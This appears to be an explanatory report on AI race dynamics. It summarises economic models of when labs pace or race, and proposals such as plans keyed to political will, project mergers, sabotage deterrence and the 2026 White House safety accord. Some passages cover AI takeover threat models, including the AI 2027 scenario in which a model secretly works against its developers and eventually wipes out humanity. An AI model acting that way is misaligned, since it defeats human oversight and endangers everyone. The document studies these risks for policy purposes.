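Anthropic's main rivals supported the September essay almost at once. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already spoken against slowing down. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, describes Demis Hassabis's support as more cautious than Sam Altman's or Elon Musk's, and says the White House pushed back.

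In his most specific commitment, Altman said he also supported giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. The White House then recommended similar steps for the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence, extending the first part of Amodei's plan beyond one company. Evaluators reduce a developer's lead only slightly, so a company can accept them without trusting its rivals to slow down.

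None of this amounted to an agreement on speed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Nolan covered the delay on the day Anthropic announced it, and neither reported a matching delay by another developer. One day is too soon to judge how other developers would respond, but Anthropic had not made its delay conditional on their response.

On November 29, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models. Amodei wanted to slow this process down, and it was now helping a rival that might be only a few months behind.

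## 2025 and 2026: Models of whether a leader can afford to slow down

When Anthropic postponed training in November 2026, it could not know whether its rivals would slow down too or take its place. The 2013 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is little help with such a decision, because each team in it chooses once, without seeing what the others do. Between December 2025 and November 2026, economists and philosophers published several new models. These differ on whether fear of a shared disaster would make anyone slow down, and most assume that everybody knows who is ahead.

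### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They took the question from Amodei's first essay on pacing, which appeared 12 days before their paper.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm, the leader, is at or below the threshold. Once the leader is above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The yearly rate of disasters, called the hazard, depends on how far the leader is above the threshold. If the leader pauses while above the threshold,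 the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance. They discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose r = 0.15, α = 0.20, β = 0.10 and g = 0.4, with the same hazard h everywhere above the threshold. The firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both move at speed 0.4, they stay on it forever, run no risk, and see their profits grow by 0.4 × 0.10, or 4% a year. Measured in years of current profit, each firm is then worth

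1/(0.15 − 0.04) ≈ 9.1

If both race, profits grow by 10% a year, but the hazard works like an extra discount rate, and each firm is worth

1/(0.15 − 0.10 + h) = 1/(0.05 + h)

Pacing is worth more than racing once the hazard, h, exceeds 6% a year. At 8%, racing is worth only 7.7, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is 55%.

### When slowing down is stable

That comparison alone does not make pacing an equilibrium, where neither firm would gain by changing its strategy on its own. Each firm might do even better by racing while the other paces. If the hazard is between 6% and 12%, pacing is stable only if each firm would notice the other breaking away and start racing too before the other gained a useful lead. The firms must also start close enough to the threshold. In the basic model, each firm sees the other's progress immediately, so a hazard of 6% is enough to make pacing stable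 for two firms that both start at the threshold.

Even then, racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds 12%. A leader on the threshold that slows from full speed to 0.4 gives up 0.6 × 0.20, or 12 percentage points of profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the leader gets 6 points back, because the rival's progress does less damage to its profits. The leader therefore weighs the hazard it avoids against a loss of 6 points if the rival also slows down, or 12 if it does not.

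| Hazard above the threshold | What is stable in the example |
|---|---|
| Below 6% a year | Racing only |
| 6% to 12% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 12% a year | Pacing, but no longer racing regardless of what the rival does |

In the middle range, both firms would rather pace than race, but they may still race because each expects the other to. Faster progress on safety means a firm gives up less by pacing. If g were 0.8, the two limits would fall to 2% and 4%.

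In the strategy that supports pacing, a follower always races until it draws level, while a leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits until either safety or its rival catches up. A leader that is going to stop does so at once if the hazard is constant, but may race a little further first if the hazard rises with distance. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does.

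A leader that follows this strategy gives up its lead, and at a hazard of 8% it is not always willing to. A leader on the threshold slows down only if it is ahead by less than about two years of full-speed progress. With a larger lead, it would lose profit for more than three years while waiting for the follower, so it does better to race forever. If the hazard is above 12%, the leader slows down whatever its lead. In the 2013 model, a longer lead always allowed more safety because a leader earned nothing from its lead except the final prize. In this model, a leader earns money from its lead every year, so it has more to lose by giving it up.

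The firms can also wait too long to slow down. At the same 8%, two evenly matched firms that are more than about seven months of full-speed progress above the threshold prefer to keep racing, because safety would need 18 months to catch up and they would be exposed to the hazard throughout.

The model's weakest assumption is that both firms know where the threshold is. Developers in 2026 disagreed about how dangerous their models were, and a company that believes it is still below the threshold has no reason to slow down. The model also assumes that safety improves at the same rate however much the firms spend on it, so a pause gives the firms more time but no extra research.

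Both firms always know who leads, so the paper's model doesn't cover mistakes about who is ahead, but its strategies suggest which mistakes would matter. A leader that wrongly thinks it is behind will race to catch up, and because the real follower is racing too, neither firm slows down. A follower that wrongly thinks it is ahead will slow down while the real leader is also slowing, which delays the catch-up but adds no danger on the threshold. If this is right, overestimating a rival, as the wartime Allies did, is more dangerous than underestimating one.

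### Progress that a rival cannot see

In an extension of the model, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm's progress stay hidden for a fixed lag until it deploys the result. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival reacts. With g = 0.4, a year of undetected racing gains the firm 0.6 years of progress. The rival will race once it finds out, but it cannot make up the difference because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

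Firms can therefore keep pacing only if the lag is short enough, and the longest lag that works depends on the hazard. In the example, the limit is about nine months if the hazard is 6.5% a year, about 19 months at 7%, and 3.4 years at 8%. At 12% or more, firms can keep pacing with any lag, because racing would be too dangerous even if the rival never noticed. Racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

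This extension assumes that a model creates no risk until its developer deploys it. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test environment, so the assumption is false for at least some dangers. If the extension included risk before deployment, secret racing would be less attractive to a firm, and a disaster could happen before the rival or the public knew that anyone had sped up.

The paper suggests that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag. That works only if the rival learns what the evaluators see, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind METR's November 2026 review. In this model, a trustworthy statement of a company's capability and speed might be enough, without details of its methods.

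*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines firms that can stop but never restart. In its model, the danger comes only from developing new technology, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, neither continues past the point where it would stop if its rival had already done so. That point can still be far too late. With one set of figures from the paper, read as yearly rates, a firm with no serious rival stops after 1.9 years, having run a 44% chance of disaster. Two evenly matched firms continue for 3.5 years, and the chance rises to 78%.

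Firms can also be slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If the average delay is too long, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would fall too far behind before its rival noticed and stopped too.

The July paper also covers a firm that suspects its rival would never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. If it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. In that case, somewhat faster detection can do harm, because a firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection makes it safe again to stop first. A company that distrusts a rival may therefore need better monitoring than one that merely lacks information about it.

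### Why knowing a rival's strength can raise the risk

In the 2013 model, letting every team see the others' capabilities raised the average risk in races where skill mattered most, but Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes pacing harder. Both results can be right, because they concern different information at different times.

In the 2013 model, teams learn how close the race is, which is fixed, and then choose their precautions once. If the race is close, each team takes fewer precautions, and there is no later move in which one could reward another for holding back. In the September 2026 model, two firms already know at the start that they are level, so further openness instead adds the chance to catch a firm that speeds up. The 2013 model also has only one winner, whereas profits in the 2026 model continue for as long as both firms avoid a disaster.

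Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, a paper that the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published in 2024, identify another difference. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of that model but let luck play a part. If one country's capability minus its precautions is higher than its rival's by d, its chance of winning is

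1/(1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With d = 0.2, the stronger country wins 73% of the time if m is 5 and 98% of the time if m is 20.

Revealing capabilities makes countries that are far apart compete less, but it makes countries that are close cut their precautions sharply. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so making capabilities public usually lowers the risk compared with each country knowing only its own. The warning from 2013 comes from the extreme case in which luck plays no part. Whether it applies to AI depends on how likely a slightly better laboratory is to win the race.

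| Model | What players learn about a rival | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Its capability, before one choice | Higher where skill matters most, lower in some other races |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same, with luck affecting who wins | Lower, unless a small advantage is nearly decisive |
| Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026 | That it has stopped, and how soon | Usually lower, but better detection can backfire at moderate trust |
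| Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026 | Its hidden progress, and how soon | Lower where it allows pacing |

Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to modelling a mistake about who leads. A country that knows only its own strength may think it is probably ahead and be wrong. But every country in the model knows the true range of possible strengths, so its guesses are right on average. The model therefore describes ignorance better than it describes an error like the Allies' long-held belief that Germany was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

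*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a country's decision to use a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the model as one where everyone knows everyone's capability. If a follower wrongly believed it had caught up, it might use the technology when it would otherwise have waited.

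Limited experimental evidence suggests that a player's position in a race affects how cautious they are. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played short, simplified races in which unsafe choices could hurt only the player who made them. Falling behind was linked to more unsafe choices. The researchers found this pattern while exploring their data, not through a test they had planned, so it needs to be replicated. If people do behave this way, wrongly believing they are behind could have much the same effect as being behind.

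### A disaster too large to deter anyone

In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a higher hazard makes firms more willing to pace themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first drafted in December 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two players race to deploy AGI, which costs I to deploy. With probability π the AGI works safely and is worth V to the first player to deploy it. Otherwise, both players lose D.

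Suppose I is 10, π is 80% and D is 100, and the loser of a safe race gets nothing. The first player to deploy expects 0.8V − 20 − 10, and the other expects −20 because it suffers the disaster too. The 20 cancels, so deploying first is better than letting the other do it when V exceeds 12.5, but it has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the suicide region. In this range, each player deploys at an expected loss because letting the other do it would be worse.

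If D doubles to 200, the lower figure stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 62.5. Making the disaster worse therefore doesn't deter any player from deploying, and only widens the range in which players deploy at a loss.

The argument depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. Tan defends this as a description of a race already under way. But if the rival would also wait, waiting avoids the expected loss of 20, and the size of the disaster matters again. Slowing down can change what the rival does in the September model but not in Tan's. Evidence on which model is closer to the truth would be more useful than further mathematical analysis, and Anthropic's six-week delay may provide some.

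A player's beliefs about how safe its rival's system is make a large difference. If a player thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%, then when D is 100 it will deploy first at any V above 6.25, half the earlier figure. If D is 200, it will deploy first however little the system is worth. Tan calls this the saviour premium. Because of it, the players most afraid of a disaster may hurry most. A player that rated its own system at 75% and its rival's at 80% would deploy first only if V were above 20 when D is 100.

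Tan proposes sharing the prize to remove the pressure. With D at 100, giving the second player 40% of the value would raise the point of deployment to 62.5, the best level for the two players together. Tan also proposes a large deposit that a developer would forfeit for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan admits that the deposit needed to match the damage from a global catastrophe would be impossibly large, although a smaller one would still help.

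Neither player leads before one of them deploys, so the formal model does not cover a leader that misjudges its lead. Tan discusses such mistakes informally. A player with reliable evidence that its rival is far from finishing can wait until deployment is worthwhile. A lagging player that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. A player that wrongly believes its rival is close could rush in the same way, and a careful player that wrongly believes its rival is far from finishing could wait too long and lose.

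### When only the leader wants to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one of two countries a head start. Their subject is a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−lead/uncertainty))

With a lead of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, that is 88%. "Uncertainty" here means doubt about what it would take to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can, not doubt about who is ahead.

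Each country either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses for complete safety. Pausing lowers its capability by 0.15. Winning safely has a value of 1, and the harm from a catastrophe is measured on the same scale. The results below assume that the loser of a safe race gets nothing.

When neither country leads, a joint pause is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6. A joint race is also stable until the harm reaches about 8.9, so between those values the countries need some way to trust each other if they are to pause. When one country has a lead of 0.2, it prefers to pause whatever its rival does once the harm exceeds about 1.4, but the follower will join it only above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The paper calls this outcome Subversion.

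They conclude that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest if the country fears a catastrophe enough. They infer from expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes that this fear has been growing since 2023. This evidence shows concern, but not how any government weighs a catastrophe against losing to a rival.

The model's weakest assumption is its definition of "pausing". A country that pauses can still win the race, and if both pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence. This is closer to careful development than to a moratorium, which would require the leader to give up more because neither country would get superintelligence until the ban ended.

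Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out uncertainty about who leads. They guess that more of it would make a moratorium easier to keep. Their formulas show that the direction of an error about the lead matters. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 2, the true lead is 0.2, and each country acts on what it believes.

| Beliefs | Leader | Follower | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
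| Both are right | Pauses | Races | 6% |
| The leader thinks it is 0.2 behind | Races | Races | 15% |
| The follower thinks it is 0.2 ahead | Pauses | Pauses | 0% |
| Both think they are level | Both pause, or both race | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% |

In this case, correcting a follower that overestimates its position would therefore raise the risk, while correcting a leader that underestimates its position would lower it. An intelligence service that wanted a pause could not assume that correcting such mistakes would always help.

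### How long an agreement would last

Earlier arithmetic about spending a lead usually assumes that a leader six months ahead can stop for six months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that it may have longer. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying, and there is less to copy as it gets closer to a leader that has stopped. If u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops, and both of those have steady rates, then

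catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

When copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, u is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. With no copying, it takes only as long as the lead. In Gan's main example, which allows for accelerating research, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted.

The benefit of using those 12 months depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI. If it can, and the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe in Gan's scenario falls from 80% to 29%. If the follower carries on to the end regardless, the pause only lowers the chance from 99% to 94%. A badly timed slowdown can increase the risk. A monthly limit on risk slows the leader late, when models are most dangerous, and lets the follower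 catch up. This raises the chance of a global catastrophe to 97%, even if the first country to finish can remove the danger.

An agreement could stop both sides at once, but Gan finds that it becomes harder to maintain over time because installed computing power keeps growing while research is on hold. A country that cheats in the second year has more chips than one that cheats in the first, so it closes the same gap sooner. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The leader has the same amount of time to discover the cheating and respond.

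Gan uses this to calculate when the pause would end. Each country's payoff is 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. A country whose cheating is caught in time gets 1.0, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%. Inspections have to be more intensive when there is less time to respond, and neither country will accept inspection costs above the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the assumed cost of inspections, the countries need at least 6.9 months to respond. The catch-up time falls to that minimum 18.9 months into the pause.

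Halving the price of inspections extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, it lasts 25.5 months. A two-month delay before a country can restart its own research shortens the agreement to 10.9 months.

These dates depend on the payoffs, which Gan chose for illustration. When Gan uses the scenario's own, much higher risks, the leader would at first rather wait than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Under these risks, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The dates also depend on an assumed growth in computing power, which a treaty limiting new chips would slow or stop.

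Near-equal rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short a time for an agreement at the baseline price. If the countries are also equal in capability, an agreement lasts 12.4 months when a country needs a 12-month lead to dominate the other, but it cannot start when a six-month lead is enough.

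Gan leaves out uncertainty about capabilities, but the example shows how a mistake about them could undermine an agreement. Suppose both sides believe the follower needs 12 months to catch up, and they set inspections to give the required 32% chance of catching a cheat. If the follower secretly has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and the chance of catching it falls to about 13%. Cheating would then be worthwhile from the first day of an agreement that both sides expected to hold for a year and a half. A mistake about which country leads does less damage in the example, because both countries face the same inspections and have the same payoffs. They would only have misjudged which of them had more reason to cheat.

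## 2024 to 2026: Plans that do not rest on one expected leader

A developer that misjudges its lead may race when it has time to wait, or stop when it has no time to spare. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers, companies and governments proposed plans that might work despite such mistakes. A developer can prepare a different plan for each situation it might face. Governments can change who is able to lead by merging projects or by threatening to sabotage any project that tries to dominate. They can also apply the same rules to every developer, so it matters less which one is ahead.

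### A plan for each level of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes five situations in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). They differ in how much political will there is to stop AI systems from taking power from people, and therefore in how much time developers get for safety work. In Plan E, for example, almost nobody is trying to prevent this, so the best use of effort is to build political will.

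None of the plans names a leader, but most of them depend on what the leader is like:

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | If an unexpected developer leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Still works if the developer's country has joined |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Works for any American company, but not if China leads |
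| C | The leading company, by spending its lead | 2 to 9 months | Works only if the new leader is just as willing |
| D | Nobody; a small team in the company does what it can | Little or none | Works only if the new leader has such a team |

One researcher, Greenblatt, tentatively guesses that the risk of an AI takeover is 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives the Plan D figure and describes that plan as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place.

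Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, while *The current bottleneck is political will* emphasises how much safer Plan A would be. Which work to prioritise depends on how easily anyone can move the world from one plan to another. If there is a 50% chance of ending up in Plan D, a safety method that lowers the risk there from 45% to 44% reduces the overall risk by half a percentage point. A political campaign would have to shift about 1.3 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A to achieve the same reduction.

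Greenblatt and a co-author later drafted a roadmap for Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. The roadmap assumes that a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months. By default, the company keeps advancing until its AI could take over both AI research and safety research, then pauses for most of its lead, keeping some so that the work afterwards is not rushed. With a six-month lead, for example, it might pause for five months. A company with a much longer lead could also pause earlier.

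The roadmap also covers a case in which slowing down early has almost no downside. If American companies coordinate well but guard their secrets badly, and China advances mostly by copying them, China will slow down when they do. American companies could then slow to the pace China would keep on its own.

The leader could instead stop and let a rival overtake it. The former leader would then put all its resources into safety research, offer the results to whoever was ahead, and show governments that it took the danger seriously. The roadmap notes that the new leader might not use the results, but warns that this is a convenient argument for a company that wants to stay ahead. It also says chief executives are unlikely to accept being overtaken.

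By the roadmap's own account, Plan C does not make anyone very safe, and an AI takeover is arguably its most likely outcome. Greenblatt's 2025 estimates were more optimistic, with the risk below 50% even under Plan D.

If the leader is careless, Plan C no longer applies. *Ten people on the inside* suggests that careful followers should then concentrate on safety research that the leader could adopt, perhaps giving this priority over reducing the risks from their own systems. If several companies are equally advanced and some are careless, safety staff at a careless company should focus on preventing it from causing a catastrophe, and leave general research to people elsewhere. The essay also recommends working now on safety methods that need few resources. These are useful whoever leads, because even a careless company may adopt them.

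Having several plans protects against the failure of any one assumption. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the plan would have only a 43% chance of working. But a developer with several plans still has to know which situation it is in. A company that prepares for Plan C expecting a nine-month lead, but is only one month ahead, has almost no lead time to use.

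### A plan for a company near the frontier

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024) for Anthropic or a developer in a similar position. He gave his own view and made no commitments for the company. He assumed that AI able to replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research, would probably arrive by 2030 if it was possible at all.

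Until then, he wrote, staying close to the frontier was perhaps the company's top priority, subject to its safety rules. A company that ran short of computing power or missed an important new method would lose most of its chance to contribute. Once AI could do research, the company would use it to solve the remaining safety problems before building anything far more capable than people. Bowman listed no tasks after that, because he expected the company to have made its most important decisions by then.

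Greenblatt plans around how much time the world will allow for safety, while Bowman largely takes the company's position for granted. For Anthropic, that assumption still held in December 2026. If Anthropic had fallen far behind, some items in *The Checklist* would have kept their value, such as demonstrating new dangers and helping outsiders strengthen their defences. But Anthropic could not have studied the most capable systems, and *The Checklist* gives no instructions for a company trailing a careless leader. A company whose top priority is staying near the frontier is also unlikely to let itself be overtaken.

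Bowman did recognise that other people would have to judge the company's decisions. He thought the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not solve itself was the lack of respected outside organisations to review developers' safety arguments. He wanted these reviewers to be so widely trusted that a developer would look suspicious if it avoided them.

### How a theft changes the leader's choice

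*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows how a leader can lose the time its plan depends on. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the world. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of its best model, which is already speeding up OpenBrain's research. China has fewer chips, but by that autumn it is only about two months behind.

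OpenBrain's staff then find evidence that a newer model, which does much of the company's research, is working against them. A committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee keeps using the model, largely because a pause would let China catch up, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other it returns to an older model, and the US government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals, which helps the company stay ahead while it builds safer systems.

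The theft does not make the newer model more dangerous, but it makes stopping look much more damaging to the company's lead. A company nine months ahead could have investigated for three months and kept most of its lead. The story is an illustration, not evidence that events will go this way. But it shows a weakness in plans to improve security only once AI can fully automate research, because a model that merely speeds up research may already be worth stealing.

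### Merging Western projects

Several people have proposed combining Western AI efforts into one project, as the government does in the second ending of *AI 2027*. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end the race between Western companies. Pooling their chips could also lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time for a pause. A single project would probably have better security, because it would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government.

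Each of these benefits might be smaller than it looks. Regulation could slow the race between companies without a merger, and competition sometimes makes companies safer, for example when they examine one another's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Bureaucracy could slow the merged project. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to pause at the crucial moment.

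Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the power the project would have. No Western competitor could expose its misconduct or offer customers an alternative, and it would work closely with the government. A small group might use it to stage a coup. Formal policies could limit its power, but Forethought points out that the project's leaders could abandon a policy more easily than they could escape competition. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good.

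This conclusion depends partly on how likely an AI takeover is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's figure of 45% for roughly today's world has more reason to tolerate concentrated power, if a merger would reduce the risk of takeover. Hadshar and Davidson doubt a merger would reduce it much.

A merger removes uncertainty about which Western company will lead, but it makes the result depend heavily on who controls the project. It also leaves the West with no second project if the merged one chooses a poor technical approach, and it does not help if China is already ahead.

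Forethought also discusses ways to limit a leader's power without merging anything. One would require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. If it normally grows tenfold in a year, the rule would limit a lead over domestic rivals to about a year, or about six months if progress were twice as fast. The rule would apply to any leader, including an unexpected one, but it would also give thieves more places to steal from and leave a careful leader less time for safety.

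A merger could also include other countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively concludes that an international project is feasible and desirable, and includes a draft treaty to create one.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Another proposal would discourage any country from trying to win outright. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country rushing to build superintelligence gives its rivals a reason to stop it, whether or not it can control the AI. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else.

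They could do so by secretly disrupting a training run or, in the extreme case, by bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already exists. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments state in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

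*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that this could become the default if sabotage is easy enough. The threat of sabotage alone might lead countries to restrain their own projects.

Deterrence does not require anyone to predict the leader, because the threat applies to whichever country tries to dominate. But rivals must notice the attempt in time, and a hidden project is the hardest kind of unexpected leader to deter. They must also choose the right target. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos sent from Britain wrecked equipment at the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's reactor experiments. Germany had decided against a full bomb programme eight months earlier. The mistake did the Allies little harm in wartime, but a strike on an American or Chinese data centre in peacetime could start a war.

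Sabotage also works less well once a model exists, because destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Even a careful leader has to worry about being attacked, since a rival may not be able to tell a safety test from preparations to dominate. Openness about data centres would help, but it might also reveal the leader's methods.

### The same rules for every developer

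Common rules apply to a new leader as soon as it takes the lead, if they cover that developer. As of early December 2026, the main American efforts still relied on companies' consent.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | Promised by Anthropic, supported by OpenAI's chief executive | Only companies that choose to admit them |
| US government tests before release | Voluntary agreements | Google, Microsoft and xAI, since May 2026; OpenAI and Anthropic under earlier agreements |
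| White House accord | Voluntary, with the first deadline on December 31 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI |
| Californian law on safety frameworks | In force | Large developers, which must publish a framework and follow it |
| American-Chinese agreement to slow AI | None | Nobody |

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation will do the testing. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that the centre will assess the risks of hacking, misuse and other threats to national security before a model's public release. A developer that leads with a model it uses only internally may never go through this assessment. The centre can examine Chinese models with public weights, but only after their release.

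President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by six companies, on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

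The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new ones. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

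Amazon, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The accord would therefore cover an unexpected leader only if it was one of the six signatories, which were already closely watched. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the commitments binding. A binding rule could apply to any American developer above a certain level of capability, including one that nobody expected to lead.

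### An agreement that includes China

An American rule cannot bind a leading Chinese developer. In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the successor to *AI 2027*, recommended that the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development together. In its scenario, they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which gives developers roughly the same ten years as Greenblatt's Plan A. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group was "not exactly de-growthers", and that people had to avoid AI's risks to enjoy its benefits.

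Such a deal would make it less important who leads, because neither country could quickly turn a lead into superintelligence. Its weak points are verification and enforcement. *AI 2040* describes some possible failures in which the monitoring works but people ignore the results. In these, regulators defer to the companies, officials approve safety arguments because they want to succeed, or a leader decides to race ahead and dares everyone else to stop him.

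*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a similar agreement. It concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information and that industry would bear costs, but argues that racing would be worse. Followers could use what they learned from inspections to catch up, so the agreement would have to hold for longer than the leader's original advantage. A leader that expected the agreement to collapse would have a strong reason not to sign.

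### Whether common rules ask too little of a careful leader

Rules that every developer will accept may be weak. The accord requires little of a company that already plans to let outside evaluators work inside it. Once the rules exist, executives and investors may treat compliance as sufficient and drop more expensive precautions. A rule for every company also has to work when the people applying it don't believe in the danger, so such rules tend to cover things that are easy to check rather than things that require good judgment.

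*The Checklist* accepts that a good policy should work for people who do not believe in it. Bowman proposes a "LeCun Test", apparently named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that AI threatens humanity's survival. The test is whether a policy would still keep another frontier developer safe if that developer adopted it and put a sceptic in charge of it. Failing that, the policy should at least make the developer's failures obvious and leave it accountable for them. Bowman thought Anthropic's policy would have trouble passing the test without outside bodies to judge safety arguments.

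Supporters of common rules can reply that a legal minimum gives a careful leader time to exceed it. Suppose a leader finishes a model four months before a follower does and wants to test it for five months before releasing it. If the follower releases without testing, the leader falls one month behind. If a law makes every developer test for three months, the follower cannot release its model until month seven, so the leader can test for five months and still be two months ahead. But this works only if the law covers the follower. A foreign rival outside the law could release its model in month four, when the leader would have had time for only one month of tests beyond the legal minimum.

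Rules can also place stricter requirements on the leader without naming it. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring developers to get a central body's approval before training an AI significantly more capable than the existing frontier. The leading developer would face this requirement first, and a follower would face it only if it tried to pass that frontier. The body would need to know about the most capable private models. Otherwise, it might ask the apparent leader to wait while a developer with a more capable hidden model continued.
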